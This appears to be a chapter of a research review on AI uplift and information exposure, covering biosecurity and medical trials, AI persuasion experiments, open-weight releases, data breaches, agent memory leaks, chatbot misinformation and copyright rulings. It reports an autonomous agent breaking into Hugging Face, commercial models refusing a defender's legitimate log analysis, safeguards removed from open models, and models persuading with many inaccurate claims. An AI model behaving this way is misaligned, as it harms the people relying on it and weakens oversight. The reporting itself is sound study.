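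Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempts still had two critical errors. Under the test's standard, a protocol with four critical errors fails, just as one with six does. But fewer errors leave less work for someone who can find and fix them, so the improvement probably helps an expert more than a beginner. When the model worked without a biologist, it averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the people using it.

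Experts disagree about who gains most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Several of Anthropic's expert testers thought that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least. One pointed out that this impression may partly come from people missing errors outside their own field.

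That warning fits what Anthropic found in September 2026 with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Reviewers caught it getting scale wrong by a factor of ten or more and presenting guesses as figures. It readily revised its plans when challenged, so users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use such weapons, and it applied the protections meant for a model that could.

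Other assessments from 2026 combine judgement with limited data. Anthropic thinks that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats those models as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry. Companies use such ratings to decide which safeguards to apply, but the ratings don't measure uplift.

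Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. Even that conclusion seems too strong for a small trial with one extreme result. The trial compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps beyond a search engine. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

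New models come out faster than good trials can be run. One of the organisers of the 2025 laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The organiser proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests done at each release correctly.

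### Medical advice and other useful work

AI's recall of useful information can also fail to help the people using it. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. People using any of three language models were no better than the comparison group at deciding what to do next, such as whether to go to hospital, and were worse at identifying which conditions might be involved. Yet the models performed strongly when they worked on the scenarios alone.

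Bean and colleagues traced the difference to the conversation. People left out information the model needed and had trouble using its suggestions. In a hypothetical case, someone might describe a severe headache but not mention a stiff neck, because they don't know that the two together can mean meningitis. A doctor would ask about the neck. The model may have learned the connection, but the patient has to mention the stiff neck for the model to recall it.

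The scenarios were simulated, and a person with a real headache might type more carefully, or panic and type less. The study also measured decisions rather than health.

Medical training doesn't guarantee a better result. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the same paper, 50 physicians reasoned about diagnoses with or without a language model. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their reasoning over conventional resources, even though the model did well by itself. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit, but the result still counts against the idea that experts will always get more out of a model because they ask better questions.

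The laboratory trial was designed to study risk, but its result on growing cells is more encouraging. Novices with models learned this skill sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without. The difference was statistically significant, but excluding people who dropped out makes it less certain that the two groups were alike. Growing cells is an ordinary skill in medical research, so this kind of help could benefit a student who wants to work on vaccines as much as someone with worse intentions.

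Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 also included a defensive exercise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did better on details, such as noticing a conflict, missing from the model's output, between two of the proposed protections.

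Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had no comparison group, and their opinion is a poor substitute for one. Nobody grew the crops, so the plans may have faults that would only show up in the field. The exercise suggests that a model can supply much of a specialist's knowledge to a capable generalist who has expert help using the model, which most clinics and farms don't have.

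Professional scientists seem to face the same limit in the laboratory as the novices did. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but benefited less from it in the laboratory than elsewhere.

### Persuading people with many facts

Access to a large store of facts could have a more direct effect in a conversation meant to change someone's mind, because nobody has to carry out a procedure after reading the model's text.

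An earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), randomly assigned the instructions that models followed when arguing about politics. Some instructions led models to make more factual claims than others, and more claims went with greater persuasion, measured by the change in people's opinions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared how well AI systems and people persuade. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI's strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, when they could practise against the AI and see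 what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness.

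This is good evidence that supplying many facts quickly makes AI more persuasive, but weaker evidence that a better memory does. Debaters who had done 16 hours of research probably knew more than they had time to type. Under the restriction, the AI still had everything in its weights but did no better than the debaters. Speed and length also changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of facts from other effects of long, instant replies.

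Accuracy made surprisingly little difference to persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. In the reproduction-number formula, a model that produces many plausible claims can therefore raise acceptance without raising usable fidelity. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so accuracy depends a good deal on who builds and instructs the model.

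The same ability can help raise money for charity. In a separate experiment, an AI or a professional fundraiser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. The fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The AI's effect on people's political views also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

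### The same gap in harmful and useful tasks

In both medical and laboratory tasks, there is a gap between the information a model has and what its users achieve with it. Patients left out symptoms, laboratory novices left out pictures, and both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad. These problems don't depend on why someone wants the information, so there is little reason to expect them to limit attackers but not patients.

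It is likely to shrink for both as models get better at asking for missing details, or do more of the work themselves. Mythos Preview already wrote protocols about as well alone as with a biologist. The user's skill may soon matter very little for tasks that end in a text or a computer program, but physical work still needs people, equipment and supplies.

An average improvement of zero is disappointing for a medical chatbot, but it offers little reassurance about attackers, because a single capable attacker may be enough. Five novices completed the core laboratory tasks with only the internet, and a trial of 153 people is too small to show whether a model would enable one more person in ten thousand to do the same.

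Mistakes also have different consequences for the two kinds of user. Participants in the laboratory could attempt each task as often as they liked, and a patient attacker with enough materials could do the same, using each failure to work out which advice was wrong. Someone deciding whether a chest pain needs an ambulance may have only one chance.

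## Observations from AI systems in public use

Trials show what people achieve with a model under controlled conditions. Evidence from outside trials comes from incidents, audits of working chatbots and court cases, and covers events such as a developer publishing a model's weights or a company leaking its customers' chats. Researchers can usually establish from these sources what became available and to whom, but they mostly have to infer how far it spread and what people did with it.

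### Weights that nobody can take back

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open model known at the time. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* placed it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many tests.

Moonshot AI's free licence lets anyone copy, change, share or sell the model, but companies that host models for others need a separate agreement once their total revenue passes 20 million dollars in 12 months. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about three and a half hours.

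Running the model is much harder. Most of K3's weights belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of these groups for each token. It therefore uses about 104 billion weights at a time, according to Dell's *Kimi K3*. But the next token may need different experts, so all the weights have to stay in the chips' memory. A machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is not enough to hold them.

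One user joined two such machines and described the set-up on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Once the weights had loaded, the machines had room for about 309,000 tokens of context, less than a third of K3's million-token window. The system wrote 17 tokens a second when handling one request. With 54 requests at once, it wrote 147 a second, or about two words a second for each. Moonshot's product site recommends 64 or more chips (Kimi, 2026). Anyone can have a copy of K3, but how many people it can answer at once depends on expensive hardware, much as Sotala argued for digital minds.

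People without the hardware to run K3 can use it through a hosting service. For example, NVIDIA (2026) added K3 to its hosted trial service in August. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, which restores some control, but only over the people who use that host.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. Deleting the original files would leave those versions online.

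The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and its British counterpart tested K3 shortly before the release of its weights, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, which had no defenders, in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks on a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The tests don't show that anyone has used K3 in a real attack.

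Open weights have also helped a defender. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Batch, OpenAI appears to have been testing the agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent the attack logs to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, another open model, on their own machines and analyzed the logs in hours instead of the usual days. None of the passwords or other credentials in the logs left the company.

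Researchers gain too, because they can test a model without going through its developer. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on a service with the provider's filter and on a copy of the official weights without one. The copy also ran with reasoning switched off, so comparing the two can't isolate the filter's effect.

### Stolen files and imitated models

Some model weights have spread without their developers' permission. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

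In October 2026, attackers twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks has therefore confirmed that the breach reached model files, but it is unclear whether the attackers obtained a model they could run.

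News reports sometimes use "leak" to mean that outsiders gained access to a model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes reports that outsiders reached an unreleased model by guessing where it was. Access alone doesn't show that anyone copied the model's weights. An operator can shut off access to a running model, but it can't retrieve a copy of the weights.

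People can also imitate a model by training another on its answers, which researchers call distillation. In September 2026, US security agencies alleged that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation resembles the slow teaching that Hinton contrasted with copying weights. The new model learns only from the answers it is trained on, so it may lack rare facts that nobody asked about. But a company can collect those answers through an ordinary account, without breaking into anything.

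### Conversations that reached the wrong people

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, was one of the customers affected by the Fireworks breaches. It had used Fireworks to sort its customers' conversations with Notion AI by topic and type of use, so that they could see how their staff used the assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) confirms that the stolen data included transcripts of these conversations from less than 1 per cent of workspaces.

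The transcripts from the vast majority of those workspaces had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from, as Arghire (2026) also reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. The missing labels protect people who asked about spreadsheets better than someone who pasted in a signed letter, because the letter itself contains a name. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords they had typed.

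Notion deleted its data from Fireworks's systems on 4 November. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) dates both break-ins to October, so the deletion could only prevent further theft.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that a digital key issued to Fireworks by Cursor, a programming company, gave access to records of what coding agents had done. The records contained credentials that nobody had removed. Those credentials led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in Cursor's extension store.

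A credential is useless if one character is wrong, so the attack depended on the records being exact. A short summary of the agents' work would probably have left the credentials out. DeChant worried about agents that keep a complete record of what they observe, and here such a record helped attackers reach a second system.

In March 2023, a bug in the software ChatGPT used for temporary data storage let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI said the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. In 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches because users had shared them by link and ticked a box that made them searchable. OpenAI then removed the option.

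In all these cases, the information came from files outside the model rather than from its weights, so filtering the training data or unlearning wouldn't have prevented any of them. Storing less information or removing credentials before storage might have prevented them.

### How a shared memory could reveal a colleague's work

No attacker is necessary if an agent stores several people's work in one place. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, illustrate this with a hypothetical research group that shares one agent:

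1. User A runs experiments in crystallography, the study of how atoms are arranged in crystals.
2. The agent learns which methods and settings User A prefers, and writes them into a "playbook" that the whole group shares.
3. The playbook now hints at what User A is working on, although User A hasn't published it.
4. Another user asks what the group has been doing.
5. The agent summarises the playbook and so reveals User A's plans.

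Every step is part of the agent's normal job. It saves whatever improves its work and has no way to tell which notes are safe to share. The leak can happen even when recall and rewriting both work perfectly. The summary doesn't need to be exact, because a rival may need only a rough idea of an unpublished project.

Bhattarai and Vu propose attaching a label such as "internal" or "confidential" to every stored item. Before the agent can save an item or show it to someone, an ordinary program outside the model checks whether the label permits it. A persuasive message that might get a language model to make an exception can't change this program's decision. The program still depends on correct labels. If the group marks the playbook "internal" when it contains a confidential plan, the program will let the plan through. If the group marks everything "confidential", nobody benefits from what the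 agent learned from User A's experiments.

### Old falsehoods and quick corrections

In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims in 35 per cent of their answers, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. They also corrected the claims more often, in 65 per cent of answers, up from 51 per cent. Both shares could rise because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which they had done 31 per cent of the time in 2024. NewsGuard linked the change to web search, which gives chatbots current information but also exposes them to unreliable sites.

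NewsGuard chose claims it knew to be false, and its prompts included leading questions and requests to write misinformation, so the 35 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary questions.

Retracted research is a harder test because the original paper may be much better known than its retraction. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers that were retracted or had other serious problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or an error. GPT-4o mini was a small model for its time, and newer chatbots that search the web are more likely to find the retraction notice.

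Web search doesn't always find the right page. In a study described in The Batch, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested six models with web search for two weeks in February 2026, using 150 new questions each day based on BBC reports in six languages. The models generally answered accurately, and when they were wrong, they had usually retrieved unhelpful articles. They did better in English and when the question contained no mistake. Someone who builds a false belief into a question is therefore less likely to get an accurate answer.

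A company can correct a hosted chatbot for all its users at once. In July 2024, after Joe Biden left the presidential race, xAI's chatbot Grok gave users the false answer that the ballot deadline for new candidates had passed in nine US states. Five states' chief election officials complained that Grok kept giving this answer for more than a week before xAI corrected it on 31 July. They said that by then people had shared the false answer in posts that reached millions.

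The correction changed what Grok told people from then on, but not the posts already in circulation. Readers of those posts would have had to come across the correction separately and believe it.

Central control can spread an error just as fast. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, and the chatbot began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI reversed the change, and the reversal also took effect for everyone. Nobody can correct downloaded model weights this way, because each person who runs them decides whether to install a new version.

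### Agents that post to one another

Moltbook, a website that opened in late January 2026, offered a chance to watch information spread among AI agents outside a laboratory. Its owner intended that agents would write the posts and people would only read them. Within days, widely shared screenshots showed agents apparently founding a religion and complaining about humans.

The security company Wiz soon found that the site had left its database open. It listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents per person. The site had no reliable way to check that an agent had written a post, so people could pose as agents. The database also exposed private messages that agents had sent each other, and keys that would have let an outsider take over their accounts.

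In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people had steered the agents on Moltbook. Many agents woke at regular intervals to read and post, so irregular timing suggested that a person had prompted them. Of six episodes that attracted wide attention, three began with accounts with irregular timing and one with an account with mixed timing. The other two began with accounts that had posted too little to judge. Four accounts, apparently under common control, had produced about a third of all comments.

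This is good evidence against treating the famous posts as spontaneous. It is weaker evidence about any single post, because an agent can post irregularly for other reasons, and an agent that posts on schedule may still be following instructions a person wrote.

It is harder still to tell whether the agents influenced each other. Two agents that post the same idea may have copied it, may run on the same model, or may have owners who saw the same screenshot. Laboratory studies of contagion among agents can control who sees what, which wasn't possible on Moltbook. Li found that the character of an opening post faded quickly in the replies, which suggests that many ideas didn't spread far within a conversation, whereas people spread the screenshots much further.

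### Courts on whether weights contain a copy

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models don't store specific training texts and only reflect what they learned from all the training data.

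On 11 November 2025, the Munich court largely agreed with GEMA. It compared the songs with the chatbot's answers and thought the matches too long and complex to be coincidence. This convinced the court, without anyone having to find the lyrics in the weights, that the models behind ChatGPT, versions 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* notes that the court treated this memorisation as a reproduction under copyright law.

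IRIS Merlin (2026), a legal news service of the Council of Europe, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court rejected a complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. ChatGPT had therefore reproduced some lyrics closely and garbled others, and OpenAI lost only over the close reproduction.

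The Munich Regional Court accepted that removing a text from a trained model is difficult, but it still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a provider might filter the model's answers, buy licences or retrain later versions. A filter works on the provider's own service, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can leave the filter out.

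The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. IRIS Merlin reports that the first court pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's highest court was due to clarify similar questions.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London took a different view in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model's weights were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds parts of the Munich court's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

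The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and both may have been right about the facts before them. Language models memorise some texts far more completely than others, so a single answer for every model and work would probably be wrong. Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a song matters most when the weights are open, because each download would also copy the song.

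### What nobody counts

People hear about cases like these for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. GEMA had good reason to choose lyrics it could show ChatGPT reproducing, so we can't tell from its victory how many other songs the models contain. Companies often have to tell customers about a breach, but someone who steals a model's weights will usually want to keep quiet. The strangest posts on Moltbook got the most attention.

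The number of cases also means little unless we know how many chances there were for one to occur. Suppose one chatbot leaks private details in one conversation in a million and handles a billion conversations a day, which produces 1,000 leaks a day. Another leaks in one conversation in 100,000 but handles only 10,000 a day, so it produces about one leak every ten days. The second chatbot is ten times as likely to leak per conversation, yet the first will look far worse in the news. Unusually, Notion gave a proportion, less than 1 per cent of workspaces, but that figure can't be used to work out how many people wrote the transcripts.

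Benefits leave fewer records than harms. Hugging Face wrote about its use of an open model because it was reporting an attack. If a clinic worker asks a chatbot about a vaccine fridge that got too warm and the right answer saves the vaccine, neither the worker nor the patient who later receives it has anything to report. Some harms also go unrecorded, such as when an employer rejects an applicant over a leaked conversation about their health without saying why.
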